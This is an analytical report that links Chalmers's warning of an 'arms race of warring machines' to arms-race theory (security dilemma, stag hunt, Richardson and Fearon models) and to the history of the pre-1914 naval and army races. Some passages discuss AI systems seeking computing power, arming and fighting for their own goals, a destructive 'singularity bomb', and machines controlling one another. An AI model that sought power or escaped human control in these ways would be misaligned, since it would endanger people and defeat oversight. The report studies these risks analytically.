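# Arms Races Between Warring Machines and the Lessons of Past Arms Races

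## What Chalmers warned of

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. People also use the phrase loosely for almost any rivalry over technology, but scholars of the subject apply a stricter test. In the historical cases, people decided what to build and whether to fight. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to races in which machines do the fighting, or in which they make those decisions too. Past arms races are good evidence about how such races would start, run and end only if machines would compete roughly as people do.

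In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists "an arms race of warring machines" among three dangers of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each generation of machines designs a better one. The other two dangers are "an end to the human race" and "the power to destroy the planet". He lists possible benefits first, such as a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty.

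He never develops the phrase. The words "arms race" occur only once more in about fifty pages, in a footnote about governments. Two years later the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 responses. Chalmers (2012) answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* but did not return to warring machines. Readers have to infer what he might have meant from the argument around the list and from remarks scattered through both papers.

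### The argument behind the list

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers thinks people will build AI because the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to copy in software, and because blind evolution has already produced human intelligence once. AI leads to AI+ because most methods of building AI, including machine learning, can be improved. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he draws on the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. All of this holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless disaster, lack of will or deliberate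 prevention stops it. He mentions global war as one such disaster, and adds that machines might cause one themselves. A war between machines could therefore cut short the intelligence explosion that produced them.

The last step depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis may not hold. If a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

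A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose processing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are programs running on those same chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but leaves room for a very large increase. An army of machines that think like people but a thousand times faster is a different opponent from an army of machines that think better than people.

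Neither explosion produces weapons by itself. Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if gains in it bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible example, since a better programmer can write a better programming machine. Making weapons is not an obvious example, because a better missile does not design missiles. Chalmers lists the capacity to create weapons with the capacities to do science, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy, and argues that most of these will explode only to the extent that they correlate with some self-amplifying capacity.

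How soon better weapons arrive depends on how closely weapon-making correlates with the self-amplifying capacity. If each generation exceeds its maker in that capacity by a ratio δ, the capacity grows at least δⁿ-fold after *n* generations. A hundredfold increase then takes at most log 100 / log δ generations, which is 49 if δ is 1.1. If the correlation is loose, a hundredfold gain in weapon-making might require a thousandfold gain in the other capacity, a ratio Chalmers uses as an illustration. The better weapons would then take at most 73 generations, and with no correlation they would never arrive. Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question, and he lists "an ability to wage warfare or make peace" among the abilities that might fail to keep up. Nothing in his argument implies that skill at war would grow faster than skill at avoiding it.

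### Rivalry in the rest of the paper

In the footnote about governments, Chalmers recalls a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. Chalmers adds that one might expect "an AI arms race" once the stakes become clear, with the US government fearing Chinese AI+ far more than its own.

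One conversation at a military academy is weak evidence about policy, but the reasoning has a precedent. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who held that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Both sides accepted that the Soviets might get ahead, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. The West Point consensus rests on the assumption that it would be very dangerous.

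Jervis's title names the underlying problem, the security dilemma, in which what one side does to be safer makes the other side less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. A security dilemma can arise even when nobody wants war or more than they already have, and formal models of arming show how far rivals can build up their arms out of mutual fear alone.

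Chalmers proposes giving early systems values friendly to people, keeping them in simulated worlds, making them averse to creating successors, and going slowly. He concedes that financial, intellectual or military competition among builders may lead them to ignore all of these precautions. His worst case is a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose first aim is to destroy the planet or some population, and whose second aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until the first aim is achieved.

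A state might want to use the version of the bomb aimed at an enemy population. The version aimed at the planet would kill its owner as well, so its only rational use would be deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes deterrence by denial, where defences make an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by the threat of punishment. A planet-killing machine could deter only by the threat of punishment.

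Chalmers also suggests, more hopefully, that machines may restrain each other. He grants that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ may make the rest of the intelligence explosion inevitable if it comes first, but one that arrives later "may be subject to controls from other AI+". He leaves open what the controls would be. Where no authority stands above the machines, deterrence is the natural candidate, but machines need arms to deter one another, so this check on the explosion could be a reason for the arms race.

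The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building such a control, an "AI Nanny" that would watch for and stop other attempts at AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted it would work. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, so by the time it was ready a more capable ordinary system would probably exist, and a single rogue project could undo the scheme.

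How builders produce the machines may matter as much as who builds them. If AI comes from artificial evolution, in which the programs that reproduce best survive, Chalmers warns that the results "are not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), one of the symposium papers, takes this further by considering a society of machines with assorted goals and a limited supply of computing power. Machines that seek computing power acquire more of it and spread, while the others die out. Soon nearly every machine seeks it and holds back from hostility only when restraint benefits it. Hutter does not conclude that they would fight all the time. He observes that human societies have mostly replaced war with economic competition, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. The selection argument also requires many separate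 machines, and Hutter himself raises the possibility of a world with one collective mind, which would have no rivals.

Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a being of any intelligence can have any values, though he admits he is not certain. If Hume is right, a machine built to win a war could become vastly more intelligent and still want to win it. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being is moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it, and sufficiently intelligent machines might not want to fight. Even if Kant is right, an arms race could begin among machines that are far from fully rational, and the security dilemma traps well-meaning rivals too.

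### Three readings of the phrase

These remarks describe three different races. The West Point footnote is about states racing to build AI first, which might end without any fighting. The singularity bomb belongs to a race between states to build machines that fight for them. So does John Campbell's "The Last Evolution", a story Chalmers mentions in his reply, in which people under attack by aliens design machines that design ever smarter machines until they can win the war. The machines that check one another, and Hutter's competitors for computing power, suggest a race between the machines themselves. The original phrase fits either of the last two, since an arms race "of" warring machines could be a race to build them, as there was once a race to build battleships, or a race between them.

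This report covers the two races that involve fighting machines. It discusses the race to build AI first only where that race contributes to them, for instance when a military system is rushed into service for fear of a rival.

In *machines as weapons*, people or states decide whether to arm and go to war, and machines do the fighting. In *machines as parties*, AI systems themselves decide whether to arm and fight, for their own goals. The distinction depends on who makes these decisions, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but it still falls under machines as weapons if people chose to build it and to go to war.

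The distinction between machines as weapons and machines as parties matters most for escalation, a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), another RAND study, describes three ways it happens. One side escalates on purpose, crosses a line it did not know the other side cared about, or makes a mistake such as bombing the wrong target. The study also calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". That can still hold when machines are weapons, though less clearly if they act very fast. It is false when machines are parties to the conflict, and conclusions drawn from the behaviour of human leaders would need a new argument to apply to them.

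Chalmers gives one reason to doubt that such an argument can be made. The economist Robin Hanson had claimed that conflict between people and machines would resemble ordinary conflict between generations, and that contracts and law could manage it. Chalmers replied that machines far more powerful than people might want nothing people could offer and have little incentive to obey human law. If their values were also unlike ours, human behavior would be a poor guide to theirs. But his reply concerns machines facing people. Between two machines of similar ability, the gap in power mostly disappears and bargaining might work again, although unfamiliar values would still make their behavior hard to predict from ours.

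### Five supposed differences

If competition between machines differs in kind from military competition between people, something specific should explain the difference. There are five main candidates, and each needs its own test. The first two arise even when machines are only weapons.

1. Machines can act faster than people can follow. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that any technology which lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross escalation thresholds sooner.
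2. Human brakes go missing. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and voters dislike casualties. The same RAND study treats American aversion to casualties as a weakness that adversaries have exploited in conflicts where the United States had little at stake, but it is also a reason to stay out of wars, and it weakens when the losses are machines.
3. AI decision makers may have different dispositions, leaning towards force or away from it more than a human leader would in the same position. If Hume is right, their intelligence alone will not reveal which.
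4. Machines may be better or worse at striking bargains and keeping them. Human leaders, as Jervis points out, cannot bind themselves or their successors. The result can be a commitment problem: a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. A machine that could prove what it will do might escape this, while one that could quietly rewrite itself might be harder to trust than any government.
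5. Machines may redesign themselves, which no battleship ever did. Self-improvement could then drive the race, and it could also change what the racers want. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right.

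## Why rivals arm against each other

Scholars have several models of how mutual fear leads rivals into a build-up that neither wants. These models help us think about machines because they separate costs, beliefs and speed of reaction, and machines might change one of these without changing the others.

### Two games of arming

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states choose at the same time whether to arm. Each would most like to be the only one armed, then for neither to arm, then for both to arm, and would least like to be the only one unarmed. The table ranks these outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first.

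| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A arms** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets its first choice by arming instead of its second. If B arms, A gets its third choice by arming instead of its fourth. B is in the same position, so both arm and get their third choice, though both would have got their second by holding back.

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that applies much the same reasoning to railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but that was better than letting Russia build alone, so the memo favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

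Coe and Dalton, in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war from 1960 to 2008. They valued military resources at market prices and each life lost at 150 times the yearly output per head of the victim's country. Where a cost of war had not been measured, they used an upper bound. War costs more than arming while it lasts, but nearly every state arms nearly all the time. The period contains no world war, and the estimate does not account for any wars that arming prevented or caused.

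A state that expects to face the same rival repeatedly has a reason to limit its arms, since arming now encourages the rival to arm later. Inspections also encourage restraint, as does splitting one large agreement into many small ones, because a state gains little by cheating on a small one.

Some rivals rank mutual restraint first and arming alone second. Jervis compares them to the hunters in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, who all eat best if they trap the stag together, but may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. Only mistrust keeps such rivals from mutual restraint.

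Even a little mistrust may be enough to make rivals arm against each other. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models a stag hunt in which a normal state prefers mutual restraint but a bad one always arms. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to a normal state, mutual arming 0, arming alone 0.5, and being the only one unarmed −1. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is bad, and assume that a normal rival holds back. Holding back is then worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, and arming is worth 0.5(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. If being the only one unarmed is worth −4, the limit falls to one ninth, and two states that both want peace will arm if each thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that the other is bad.

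More accurate observation does not always solve this problem. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a repeated version of the game in which each side sometimes mistakes the other's restraint for arming, and neither knows what the other thinks it saw. A single mistake can then start a long conflict, and such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when mistakes are extremely rare.

### When the security dilemma is severe

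Given these traps, Jervis asks why states are not always at war. Part of his answer is that many of them can survive a nasty surprise. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong powers all around it, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs rather than wait.

He also points to weapons and geography, which can give the offence an advantage by making it easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking force, each response in a build-up can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the build-up settles down. In a crisis, forces that do better by attacking than by waiting, such as missiles that an enemy can easily destroy on the ground, create a first-strike advantage, which gives a state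 that expects war a reason to start it.

It also matters whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks it is often possible. Fortresses cannot be used to invade, and heavy mobile guns are most useful to a side that needs to break through fortresses. Some weapons are harder to classify, such as the anti-aircraft missiles that covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

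Combining the two questions gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Severe security dilemma; even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Milder security dilemma; both sides can often be safe at once |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; preparations give warning | Safest; peaceful states have no need of offensive weapons |

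Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 was close to the top left, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack was easy. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them of this, until trenches and machine guns proved otherwise. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. Mistaken beliefs about new weapons can therefore drive a race that the weapons do not justify, and the newer the weapons, the less evidence there is to correct the mistake.

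A weapon's place in the table does not depend on whether it is autonomous. A fixed gun that shoots down incoming missiles is defensive and a long-range drone mostly is not, whether a person or a program aims it. But two drones may differ only in their software, which nobody can inspect from outside, and this could push rivals towards the top row.

It is unclear how much of history the security dilemma explains. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being stunned by a later article in which Jervis argued that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

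### Restraint or strength

A state with a hostile neighbour has to decide whether conciliation or firmness is safer. *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a memo for a 2017 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares two accounts of how wars begin, which lead to opposite answers.

In the spiral model, one side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, which seems to call for more punishment. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself in this way. The advice under this model is to conciliate. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions, believing these will improve the other's behaviour. The other concludes that threats work, demands more, and ignores the final warning, even though it is meant seriously. The advice under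 this model is to stand firm.

Governments have misjudged their rivals' intentions in both directions. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Jervis points out that anyone who believes this will take a frightened rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed that needless hostility had caused the First World War.

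According to the course memo, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state reads any concession as weakness. Conciliation is safer if the rival's claims are legitimate, or if the rival sincerely believes they are. It is riskier if the rival is strong, because a strong rival is more likely to think its threats won the concession, or if the concession would help the rival take more.

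Why rivals arm remains a question about people if machines are weapons, but if the machines are themselves the rivals, some causes of spirals might disappear. The causes given in the memo are patriotic schoolbooks and wishful thinking about one's own conduct, and a machine need not be influenced by either. But the states in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model have no such failings and still arm out of mistrust, so clearer thinking would not be enough to prevent spirals.

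### Richardson's equations

These models do not describe how fast a build-up goes or where it stops. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to do so with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.

- **Reaction (ky and lx).** Each side builds faster the more arms the other has. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly it reacts.
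- **Fatigue (−ax and −by).** Each side builds more slowly, or cuts back, the more arms it already has to pay for and maintain.
- **Grievance (g and h).** These constants are positive for a side with a complaint against the other and negative for a contented one.

If y stays fixed, x settles where ax = ky + g, so each extra unit of y raises the level where x settles by k/a. Likewise, each extra unit of x raises the level where y settles by l/b. A full round of reactions therefore turns one extra unit into kl/ab units. When ab > kl, this is less than 1, so each round is smaller than the last and the arms levels converge to a stable balance.

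The formal derivation gives the same result. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from their balance levels. Then dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. This equation always has two real roots, whose sum, −(a + b), is negative and whose product is ab − kl. Both roots are therefore negative, and disturbances die away, exactly when ab > kl.

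If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, two sides that start with no arms each level off at 20, because 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k and l are 1.2 instead, kl (1.44) exceeds ab (1) and the arms levels never settle. They pass 50 after about 3.5 time units, 150 after about 7 and 350 after about 10.4, then double roughly every 3.5 units.

Even contented states can race. If k and l stay at 1.2 but g and h are −10, neither side has any complaint, yet the balance, now at 50 each, is unstable. Both sides disarm if they start at 40 but race if they start at 60. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the equations, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

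### The evidence from 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances were alike (k = l and a = b), which let him add the equations. The combined budget should then grow at a rate of k − a times its excess over a fixed level. He plotted each year's increase against the average budget for that year, and the four points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line's slope was k − a, about 0.73 a year, and growth was zero at a combined budget of about £195 million.

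| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combined budgets (£ million)** | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| **Excess over £195 million** | 4.2 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 43.7 | 94.0 |

Richardson counted trade as the opposite of arms, and took £195 million to be the military spending that goodwill between the alliances could have absorbed. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly above that, and the excess more than doubled every year.

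This is weak evidence, because a line with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to four points, and the totals leave out Britain. Adding the budgets together also hides whether each side was reacting to the other. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that exponential growth could equally come from arms industries and other pressures inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third country. The separate budgets do not settle the matter. German spending hardly moved between 1909 and 1911, while French spending rose by more than a sixth. German spending then jumped by 40 percent in 1913, which could be a delayed reaction or have another cause.

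Smith reports that later research has found little evidence that stable equations of this type describe how rivals' military spending interacts. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are also vague enough that researchers can keep changing the measures until something fits. They are best used for reasoning about arms races rather than forecasting them.

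### Delay and speed

Richardson's rivals react instantly, but real ones have to gather intelligence, hold debates and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, examine what happens if both sides respond to the arms levels of some earlier time, t − τ:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

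The condition ab > kl is no longer enough. The delay τ must also be shorter than

τ* = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)].

This corrects a 1978 paper by W. W. Hill, which gave a limit three times too long. In the first example above, where both sides settle at 20, ab − kl is 0.75 and the limit is π/3, or about 1.05 time units. With a longer delay, each side corrects for a situation that has already passed, overshoots, and then has to make a larger correction, so arms levels swing more and more widely around 20. In this example, the gap between the two sides becomes unstable before their total does, so they take turns being ahead.

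What happens next depends on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. If it levels off, Faria and Martynyuk expect a lasting cycle of build-ups and lulls. If it accelerates, a small shock can send the race out of control.

The formula can also illustrate the effect of faster machines, though this example is derived here and is not a result from the paper. If machines make everything ten times faster, k, l, a, b, g and h are multiplied by ten and the delay is divided by ten. The limit on the delay also falls to a tenth, so a stable balance remains stable and an unstable one remains unstable. Arms pass through the same levels in a tenth of the time.

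Suppose that the time unit is a year and that people need six months to notice a change and approve a response. This delay is well within the limit of 1.05 years. If machines make every reaction ten times as strong per year but approval still takes six months, the limit drops to about 38 days. The delay is then almost five times too long, and the balance is lost because only part of the system has become faster.

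In the equations, having people decide faster, or removing them, would restore stability. But the equations include human deliberation only as a delay and omit its benefits, such as recognising a false alarm.

The result also depends on the questionable assumption that the delay applies to each side's own fatigue as well as to its view of the rival, as if governments found out late what their own forces cost. If each side instead felt its own costs at once and were slow only to see the other's arms, ab > kl would guarantee stability however long the delay. The model also gives every reaction the same delay, which Faria and Martynyuk acknowledge is a simplification. Its growing oscillations would eventually take arms below zero. At most, the calculation shows how a mismatch in speed could upset a balance.

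### Which terms machines would change

The reaction coefficients k and l would probably rise if machines could detect a rival's build-up and produce weapons in response more quickly. The fatigue coefficients a and b might fall, because Richardson interpreted fatigue as the expense and weariness of keeping up defences. In practice these fall on taxpayers and soldiers, and machines do not get weary. In the first example, reducing a and b from 1 to 0.6 raises the balance from 20 to 100 each, and at 0.5 there is no balance.

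Some fatigue would remain, however, because machines need chips, metal and electricity. When machines are the weapons, taxpayers still have to pay for these. When machines are the parties, there may be no taxpayers, but computing power used for weapons is not available for the machines' other goals.

It is also unclear what the fatigue term measures. Smith points out that its coefficient could stand for exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia, or how fast a state adjusts its arms to the level it wants. Machines might well reduce exhaustion but speed up adjustment, and these changes would move the coefficient in opposite directions.

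Programmers could also choose the rule by which a machine reacts to its rival's arms. Richardson considered a rule under which each side responds to the gap between the other's arms and its own. This rule is always stable if both sides respond without delay. He rejected it as a description of states because arms races occur, but a machine could follow it if its owners were willing to settle for matching the enemy.

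Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That description could fit a weapons programme that runs on preset responses rather well, but it fits much less well if the machines are parties that can plan ahead.

### Rivals that choose

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically and have no option to attack. He also criticizes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a state that cheats faces retaliation in the next round. In reality, a state that gets far enough ahead may conquer its rival and never face retaliation.

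In Fearon's model, each of two states decides in each period whether to add a unit to its stock of arms and then, after seeing what the other has built, whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If both states have *n* units and only one builds, that state will have *n* + 1, which is too few to win when *n* + 1 < *mn*, that is, when *n* > 1/(*m* − 1).

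Two similar states that care enough about the future build up their arms until neither could attack successfully by adding one more unit. If a successful attack takes three times the defender's arms, they stop at 1 unit each. If it takes 1.5 times, they stop at 3, and if it takes only 1.1 times, at 11. In this model, the danger is falling behind early, since that invites attack. An agreement to stop at a lower level would not hold, because either side could gain by breaking it.

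A unit here is the amount a state can build before its rival can respond. If automated factories produce ten times as much in that interval, the stable level of arms is ten times as high. If detection and response also become ten times faster, the level stays the same. As in the delay model, greater speed can change a great deal, but mainly when some steps speed up more than others.

Richardson's equations also omit a danger that arises when states choose how much to arm. Reaching a stable level may cost so much that states prefer to fight at once. In one of Fearon's examples, where a small lead in arms gives a large advantage, the stable level is 6 units each. States that start with 3 or fewer would rather fight at even odds than pay for the build-up, while states that start with 4 or 5 build up to 6 and remain at peace. A bargain over territory would not solve this commitment problem, because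 both sides would still need costly defences.

The model is limited because it includes no first-strike advantage and lets each state know exactly what the other wants. When one state wants conquest and the other wants only safety, neither can be sure whether the other will build next, so a wrong guess can still lead to war. This happens less than 2 percent of the time in Fearon's five numerical examples of this kind.

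Cheaper weapons look dangerous in Richardson's equations because they lower "fatigue", the restraint that the expense of arms puts on further arming. As fatigue falls, both sides hold more arms, and if it falls far enough, their arms levels never settle. In Fearon's model, cheaper weapons have no clear effect on the risk of war. States need more arms to be safe from each other, but each unit costs less, so the total burden may rise or fall.

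## How the races in battleships, armies and nuclear weapons went

Real arms races also depended on things the models leave out, such as parliaments that refused new taxes and observers who miscounted the other side's ships. Four examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany, the race between Europe's armies just before the First World War, the naval rivalry that a treaty interrupted in 1922, and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

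### Battleships, 1898 to 1912

Germany started the naval race to gain leverage over Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, got navy laws through the German parliament in 1898 and 1900, and the second set a target of 38 battleships. He aimed for two German capital ships (a navy's largest warships) for every three British ones, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Naval strategists commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its enemy's had an even chance in battle, according to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. Tirpitz expected Britain to make concessions rather than risk such a battle.

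Mutual fear therefore explains little about how this race began. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that this was typical of the period, and that leaders saw build-ups both as threats and as opportunities to deter and coerce their rivals.

Tirpitz's plan had an obvious weak point, because Britain could sink the German fleet until it reached two-thirds of British strength. In Fearon's model, a state that falls behind faces the same danger. Tirpitz therefore asked for the ships in stages, stayed vague about the final goal, and refused to negotiate until the fleet was finished. This worked for some years because Britain was more worried about France and Russia.

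In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns and could make 21 knots. Earlier battleships had four such guns and made 18 knots. The new ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, according to the historian Eric Dorn Brose's *Arms race prior to 1914 armament policy* in 1914-1918-online. At the end of 1908 Britain had ten battleships of the new type and Germany had nine.

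Part of this was Britain's own choice. Its Liberal government wanted money for social programmes and cut its order to two capital ships for 1908–9, just as a new German law raised Germany's rate from three a year to four. Britain also could not have kept the old count for long by leaving *Dreadnought* unbuilt, since the American and Japanese navies were already working on ships with similar armament.

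### The scare of 1909

In early 1909 British ministers came to believe that Germany was secretly building warships faster than its naval law allowed. The law guaranteed funding for each year's ships in advance, so German yards could start early at little risk. The arms firm Krupp had expanded, the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel for guns and armour, and shipyards were collecting materials for two ships ahead of time. British politicians made two forecasts of how many new capital ships Germany would have by spring 1912. Tirpitz then gave his own figure for late 1912.

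| Forecast by | German ships in 1912 | Ships included |
|---|---|---|
| Tirpitz | 13 | Five begun or ordered before 1908, plus four each for 1908 and 1909 |
| Herbert Asquith, prime minister | 17 | The same, plus the four due to start in 1910 |
| Arthur Balfour, leader of the opposition | 21 | The same, plus the four due to start in 1911 |

The right-hand column is inferred from the arithmetic, but it shows how little the sides disagreed about. Everyone knew what the German law provided for, and they disputed whether Tirpitz would get one or two years ahead of its schedule.

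Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that "we do not know, as we thought we did" how fast Germany was building. An opponent still held the admission against him a year later, reading the words back to him in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1910). The Spectator (1909) found the government's forecasts so confused that it declined to discuss them.

The evidence of German cheating was ambiguous, because a factory large enough for the lawful programme looked much like one intended for a secret programme. In Hansard (1909), McKenna says the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since the winter of 1907–8. Germany needed the extra capacity to carry out its published law, and the Admiralty had seen no sign at that time that Germany meant to build early.

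An inspection would have settled the matter, and on 10 March Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed letting each country's naval attaché visit the other's shipyards. Germany refused. Sondhaus attributes the refusal to Tirpitz's wish to hide the size and quality of his latest designs, since he had no need to hide how many ships he was building. Tirpitz's figure of 13 became public a week later, after Parliament had begun its debate, and few people in Britain believed it.

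Parliament approved four ships at once and four more if needed, and the government ordered all eight. Sondhaus concludes from the recorded construction dates that the feared German acceleration never happened. Germany had started one battleship, the *Oldenburg*, a month early.

### How the naval race ended

The eight ships more or less decided the race, and Tirpitz nearly admitted this in May 1909. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 capital ships of the new type in service or under construction. Germany had 26, still short of the 30 it needed for the two-thirds ratio its plan depended on.

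The two governments negotiated on and off until 1912. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, but Britain would not leave France and Russia to be defeated. Tirpitz's own offers were hard to take seriously. In January 1909, for example, he proposed that Germany build three capital ships a year and Britain no more than four. Over nine years, that would have given Germany three more ships than its existing law provided for.

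In the end, Germany ran short of money. Until 1913 the national government could tax consumption but not wealth, and it borrowed to pay for half of its new battleships. Germany also had to pay for one of the largest armies in Europe, whereas Britain's was small. In the winter of 1911–12 Germany decided to put the army first, and its shipbuilding budget fell by 15 percent.

### Armies, 1910 to 1914

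The race on land began with Russia's recovery. Defeat by Japan in 1905, followed by unrest and poor harvests, had left Russia unable to threaten its western neighbours. Once its revenue recovered, it reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could call up reservists and bring units to wartime strength faster. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, regards this reform as the best candidate for the start of the race. The reform was fairly defensive, since Russia moved troops back from the German frontier, adopted a cautious war plan, and wanted an army that could fight in any direction, but Berlin and Vienna paid attention mainly to how quickly the army could now prepare for war.

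A series of diplomatic crises then led worried governments to pass laws expanding their armies. Germany passed an army law in 1912, after its navy had proved of little use in a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911. War in the Balkans led it to pass a larger one in 1913. France responded by extending military service from two years to three, and Russia approved what it called the Great Programme in 1914. Brose gives the numbers of men under arms in peacetime.

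| | 1911 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | 613,000 | 811,000 |
| **Austria-Hungary** | 353,000 | 494,000 |
| **France** | 594,000 | 850,000 |
| **Russia** | 1,345,000 | About 1,300,000, with 1,885,000 planned for 1917 |

German spending on the army rose by two-thirds between 1911 and 1913. Richardson's line fitted these budgets closely, but the laws that increased them came in bursts after particular crises, which his equations do not include.

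The armies competed for trained men and quick mobilisation more than for better weapons. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Speed mattered because Germany's war plan depended on most of its army marching through Belgium and defeating France in time to turn east before Russia was ready. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed to build railways that by 1917–18 would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster. Belgium was also strengthening the garrisons of the fortresses that Germany had to capture in the first days.

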